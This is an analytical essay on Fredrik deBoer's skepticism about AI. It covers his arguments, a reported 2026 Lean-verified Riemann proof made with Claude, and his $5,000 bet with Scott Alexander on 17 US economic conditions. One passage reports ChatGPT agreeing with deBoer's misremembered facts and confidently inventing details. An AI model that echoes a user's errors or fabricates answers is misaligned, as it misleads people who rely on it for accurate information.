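Two events are a very thin basis for a forecast, and the calculation assumes that the next lifetime will bring roughly as much progress as the last. But DeBoer's own account of history clearly shows that 0.03 percent is wrong for inventions. He thinks the advances from about 1830 to 1970 were immensely more important than the iPhone, yet those 140 years are only 0.05 percent of his 300,000 years. Someone in 1880 who followed his rule would have doubted that anything unusual was happening.

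DeBoer's warning about vanity still holds, and so does his demand for strong evidence, since he allows that a special period is possible. Alexander agrees that evidence should override the starting estimate. He puts the chance of being born in Los Angeles at 0.05 percent, but says a baby who could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number. DeBoer saw no comparable evidence in AI in 2024.

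### *The Rage of the AI Guy*

By 2025 deBoer was asking why people wanted so badly to believe in AI. *The Rage of the AI Guy* gives two causes. Many people are deeply dissatisfied with modern life and doubt that gradual change can improve it, and everyone tends to think their own time is the most important. He believes that AI appeals to them as an escape from commuting, student loans and, eventually, death. His first example is an article by Alexander on screening embryos for desirable traits. DeBoer found it careful and well informed until Alexander asked, in passing, whether people would still be growing old and getting diabetes in 2070.

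This may well explain some of the enthusiasm, and deBoer is right that Alexander's aside needed more support. But people who want something to be true for bad reasons can still be right about it.

DeBoer compares AI with the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, which scientists declared complete in 2003. He says brilliant people expected it to transform medicine and perhaps end death, but the consequences were "notoriously underwhelming". The comparison is a fair warning about experts' confidence, but the genome project looks more like a slow success than a failure. The embryo screening that deBoer says might "prove to be a big deal" depends on reading genomes. In another essay that year, *The Indoor Plumbing Test*, he predicted that the next real revolution would probably come from genetic engineering.

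DeBoer's argument about speed has a similar problem. He wants to see changes as visible as those cars made to the American landscape within 25 years of reaching ordinary buyers. By that standard, ChatGPT has until 2047. He was judging it after less than three years, though he concedes that it is early.

Much of the essay is a reply to Yascha Mounk, a political scientist and commentator. By deBoer's account, Mounk identified three ways of denying AI's importance: calling it incompetent, calling it a "stochastic parrot", and saying that its economic effects are overstated. DeBoer thought Mounk was mainly angry with the essayist Jia Tolentino for writing that she didn't like or use LLMs. He guessed that Mounk felt judged because he had LLMs do most of his own writing.

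DeBoer offered no evidence for this beyond the tone of Mounk's essay. Mounk called the sentence libelous. DeBoer then added a note saying he believed Mounk, who says he does not use LLMs that way, and asking readers to take this into account. But he left the sentence in place and still called it a "perfectly natural supposition". The guess was unfair and irrelevant to whether Mounk was right about AI.

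"Stochastic parrot," a term from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, is a label for the view that language models recombine patterns in text without understanding or reasoning. DeBoer accepts the view entirely. He writes that an LLM has no "mental space in which reasoning could occur" and that what it can do is beside the point, since the claim concerns how it works. Yet he also cites ChatGPT's loss at chess to a 1970s video game console as evidence. If poor performance is evidence that a model can't reason, good performance must be evidence that it can. He adds that LLMs usually generate text saying they can't reason, which is poor evidence if they only repeat patterns.

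DeBoer's practical objection is that models hallucinate, meaning they confidently make things up. He misremembered the contestants on an old television show, asked ChatGPT about them, and it went along with his mistake. He argues that even rare hallucinations are a problem for critical work, because a person then has to check everything and the machine saves little labor. He also described a future he called plausible but not certain, in which progress stalls, companies find LLMs too unreliable for their main business, and nobody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

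### The test of late 2026

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with Claude, the company's LLM-based AI, according to "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" in the newsletter Understanding AI (November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

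This result makes several of deBoer's claims out of date. In 2023 he said that to impress him, AI would have to do something today that people can't do themselves. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. Alpöge guided the approach, so Claude did not do the work alone. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Neither of them could have copied the proof, and it can't be an average of earlier proofs, because there were none.

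One can still ask whether Claude understands mathematics as a person does. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell credits AI with real achievements in mathematics and biology but doubts that it has a humanlike understanding of the world. Her position is reasonable, but it is much harder to maintain that a system can't reason when it has helped produce a very long chain of valid deductions that nobody had found before.

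However, the proof does not refute deBoer's point about errors. Small error rates add up over a long job. If a system gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't correct itself, it has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

Mathematics avoids much of this trouble because Lean catches any invalid step with almost no human labor. A nurse who gets a wrong answer about a dose has no such checker. Bender and Hanna, in *The AI Con*, warn that companies are already introducing unreliable AI products in health care, education and law enforcement. But deBoer goes too far when he says that the rate of error doesn't matter. Hospitals employ doctors even though doctors make mistakes. To decide whether to use AI, a hospital would have to know how often it is wrong compared with the staff, how bad the errors are, and how easily someone can catch them.

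The proof also does little to answer *The Indoor Plumbing Test*, in which deBoer asks people who rank the iPhone among the greatest inventions to imagine a month without their phone and then a month without a toilet. A new theorem, however famous, doesn't change daily life as running water did. He predicted that in ten years life would be more or less the same, and that war, peace and the distribution of wealth would affect people's well-being far more than AI. "I'd put money on it," he wrote, and in February 2026 he offered to bet $5,000 on AI's economic effects.

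## The 2026 wager on AI and the economy

DeBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that AI would not "meaningfully disrupt the economy" over the next three years. Alexander had reviewed *The Cult of Smart* and disputed the temporal Copernican principle. DeBoer set out 17 conditions for the US economy. He wins if all of them hold on February 14, 2029, and loses otherwise.

Shortly before the offer, deBoer published *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?*, a reply to the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, who wanted people to pay more attention to AI. Douthat's example was Moltbook, an online forum where AI agents talk to one another. DeBoer replied that the agents were only feeding each other prompts, and that in 2026 he wanted to see what AI was doing now rather than hear more predictions. He also returned to his indoor plumbing argument, adding that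 nobody has to write essays defending fire or electricity.

One of his readers objected that the car did not look revolutionary in 1880 either. This is a good objection to the essay, which, unlike the wager, gives no date by which an important technology should have become obvious.

### A "normal" economy

DeBoer chose economic statistics because he thinks AGI and "the Singularity" have no scientific definition. *AI and the Economy*, by the economist Arnold Kling, quotes deBoer's complaint that such terms "let people move the goalposts endlessly". DeBoer argues that if AI is about to transform everything, the change should appear in figures for jobs, wages, output or inequality.

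The table gives his conditions in shortened form. The percentages come from Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, a prediction market where people trade play money on each condition separately. A price of 89 percent means traders give the condition about an 89 percent chance of holding. BLS is the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and productivity is output per hour of work. The Gini coefficient measures income inequality from 0, when all households have the same income, to 1, when one household receives all the income.

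| Group | Condition | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Labor market | Unemployment is at most 18% | 89% |
| | At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are working or looking for work | 87% |
| | No single BLS occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |
| Growth | Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
| | Productivity has grown by at most 8% in any year and 20% over three years | 78% |
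| Prices and markets | The S&P 500 is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level | 87% |
| | Inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year | 89% |
| Companies | The median Fortune 500 profit margin is between 2% and 35% | 88% |
| | The five largest companies make up at most 65% of the S&P 500's value | 91% |
| White-collar work | Employment in professional and business services has fallen by at most 35% | 87% |
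| | Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers has fallen by at most 45% | 85% |
| | The real median wage in computer and mathematical occupations has fallen by at most 60% | 92% |
| | College graduates' median earnings are at least 30% above those of high school graduates | 87% |
| Inequality | The Gini coefficient is below 0.60 | 92% |
| | The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
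| | The top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
| | Median household income has fallen by at most 40% relative to the mean | 89% |

Most of these limits are far from normal economic conditions. Unemployment was a little over 4 percent when deBoer made the offer, so it would have to more than quadruple to exceed its limit. GDP could grow by 10 percent a year, several times its usual rate, and still end up within its limits.

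DeBoer could lose on productivity even if no single year broke the annual limit, because growth of 8 percent in each of three years would compound to 26 percent, above the 20 percent limit for the whole period. An average of about 6.3 percent a year would be enough to reach 20 percent. Productivity grew by 2.7 percent in 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a machine-written summary of an interview with him. That is nearly double the average for the previous decade, but three more years at that rate would compound to only 8.3 percent.

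In the interview deBoer also argued that the internet and the smartphone changed how people live, yet American productivity and GDP are growing at about the same rate as in the mid-1990s. This comparison leaves out the period from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, when productivity grew by nearly 3 percent a year. Economists generally credit computers with much of the increase. Still, a boom of that size would not come close to breaking the limits in his bet, so the history supports the bet better than it supports his claim that the internet left growth unchanged.

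### Why safe conditions can make a risky bet

DeBoer needs all 17 conditions to hold, so small risks add up. If each condition had a 97 percent chance of holding, and the failure of one didn't change the odds of the others, the chance that all of them hold would be 0.97 to the 17th power, or about 60 percent.

In late February, traders on a second market, Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, put the chance that all 17 would hold at 61 percent. One trading account, run by an AI model, suggested 85 to 90 percent instead.

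The prices in the table seem to imply a much lower figure. The two lowest prices, for the conditions on occupations and productivity, are 71 and 78 percent, which multiply to 55 percent. Multiplying all 17 prices gives 8 percent.

But multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the conditions are independent, and they aren't. Suppose that in 100 possible futures, the occupation condition fails in 29 and the productivity condition fails in 22. If the failures are unrelated, they coincide in about six futures, so at least one condition fails in 45 and both hold in 55. But the same cause, such as AI doing much of people's work, could easily make both fail. If productivity soars only in futures where some occupation also collapses, all 22 productivity failures fall among the 29 occupation failures, and both conditions hold in 71.

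The upper limit on GDP adds very little risk beyond the productivity limit. For GDP to rise by more than 35 percent without productivity rising by more than 20 percent, Americans would have to work at least 12.5 percent more hours.

Even if the conditions are correlated, the chance that all of them hold can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, here 71 percent. A joint price of 61 percent is consistent with traders expecting most of the failures to happen together. The two markets are also imprecise. A price of 92 percent implies an 8 percent chance that the Gini coefficient reaches 0.60 within three years, which seems far too high. But a trader who is sure it won't happen has little reason to correct the price, since she would tie up her play money until 2029 for a gain of 9 percent.

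### The weakest condition

The condition on occupations is the one most likely to make deBoer lose the bet, partly because he didn't define "category". The federal classification that the BLS uses has 23 major groups, such as legal occupations or food preparation, and 867 detailed occupations, some of them very small. Traders on Manifold disagreed about which level he meant.

The chance that some category loses half its jobs in three years depends heavily on whether jobs are counted by broad group or by individual occupation. If each of 23 groups independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a loss, the chance of at least one would be about 2 percent. With the same chance for each of 867 occupations, it would be 58 percent. A broad group is also much less likely than a narrow one to lose half its jobs. One trader noted that the largest change the BLS projects for any major group over the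 decade to 2034 is a 12.4 percent increase.

Another suggested interpreters and translators as an occupation where existing AI could eliminate many of the jobs. Kling called the condition rash because some tiny category might go from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. In *zeshen's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, zeshen took deBoer's side on every condition except this one.

A job category can also shrink because it is redefined, without anyone losing a job. The trader who cited the BLS projections warned that they can be badly wrong. In 2014 the agency expected healthcare support jobs to grow by 23 percent in ten years, and they grew by 88 percent, but much of that increase probably comes from a 2018 revision that moved personal care aides into the group. A similar revision before 2029 could halve another category.

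DeBoer could have fixed most of this by specifying the major groups or setting a minimum size. Under the wager's terms, he could lose $5,000 because a few thousand people changed jobs, even if the economy were otherwise normal.

### Disruption that would count as normal

The more common complaint was that the other conditions are too easy for deBoer to meet. A trader on Manifold called the wager self-defeating, because even growth just short of deBoer's limits would be unprecedented, and he would still win.

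AI could meaningfully disrupt the economy without breaking any of the wager's conditions. Suppose AI raises productivity by 19 percent over three years while unemployment climbs to 17 percent. If the labor force and the hours of those still employed stay the same, total hours would fall by about 13 percent and output would rise by about 3 percent. More than one worker in eight would have lost a job, in the worst labor market since the 1930s.

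DeBoer defended the limits in a comment under Kling's post. The conditions don't ask what caused a change, so he would also lose if a war or a pandemic wrecked the economy. He pointed out that unemployment had reached 15 percent only about five years earlier for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. He meant the pandemic, when the rate peaked at 14.8 percent in April 2020. (TBPN Digest wrongly assigns the 15 percent to the 2008 financial crisis, after which unemployment peaked at 10 percent.)

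This is a fair reason for a limit of 18 percent. He could have set a lower limit and excluded disasters unrelated to AI, but then the two men might have spent 2029 arguing about what caused a recession. He wanted to use statistics to avoid such arguments.

Kling, setting aside the occupation condition, gave deBoer about a 60 percent chance of winning. That is startlingly low for conditions this loose, since it leaves a 40 percent chance of an economic upheaval by early 2029. Kling still expects many or all of the benchmarks to be breached within six or eight years, and thinks that students who already work with AI agents will far outperform today's workforce.

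A win for deBoer would therefore be only weak evidence for his view. Suppose a win is 95 percent likely if his view is right and 60 percent likely if Kling's is. A win should multiply the odds in favor of deBoer's view by only about 1.6, because Kling also expected it. A loss should multiply the odds in favor of Kling's view by 8, provided that AI caused the loss.

### Alexander's answer

Alexander declined the three-year bet and proposed a longer one. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, a post on another Substack newsletter, quotes his reply. He wrote that his median date for AGI was the early 2030s and that effects this large might take a few more years, and added, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game." The post describes this as a conditional acceptance, but it was a counteroffer, and the two had not agreed on any terms when deBoer gave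 his interview on February 18.

DeBoer took the reply as an example of the "motte and bailey", making an extravagant claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He had called Alexander a signatory of "the AGI 2027 thing", meaning *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write in which AI overtakes human abilities within a few years.

The accusation doesn't fit Alexander well. He points out in *My AI Opinions* (June 2026) that when the scenario appeared, he gave only about a 20 percent chance that events would move that fast. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and puts the chance of it at 25 percent by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045.

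He also separates what AI can do from what employers use it for. His term "diffusion gap" refers to the time between AGI and the point when AI actually does half of knowledge work. He gives a 25 percent chance that this gap lasts less than three years and a 50 percent chance that it lasts less than ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread through most jobs after becoming invaluable in them, but he thinks AI has spread faster so far. Regulation could slow adoption, but an AI that can do office work could also install itself, connect itself to a company's systems and train the staff.

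These estimates are why he refused three years. If the two are independent, the chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and then takes over half of knowledge work in under three years is about 6 percent, and even then the takeover could come after February 2029. A single condition could fail much sooner, but Alexander had no reason to think that one probably would.

The 2036 end date is also risky for him. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, more than half of all jobs are automated by the late 2030s, and GDP rises sharply around the same time. A bet that ended in 2036 could end just before the most dramatic changes. He would be relying on the early effects to break one of the 17 conditions, which is plausible but far from certain. The wager gave deBoer a chance to bet on almost exactly what he had predicted in *The Indoor Plumbing Test*, that life would be more or less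 the same in ten years.

His complaint is much fairer when applied to people who run AI companies. The day before the wager's start date, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. A three-year bet would leave ample time for that automation to affect employment.

DeBoer's other target was Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. TBPN Digest attributes to Amodei a claim that AI will destroy half of all jobs within a couple of years. In May 2025, Amodei gave Axios a narrower forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. DeBoer would lose the wager if unemployment reached 20 percent, but he could still win if it reached 10 percent, more than double its 2026 level.
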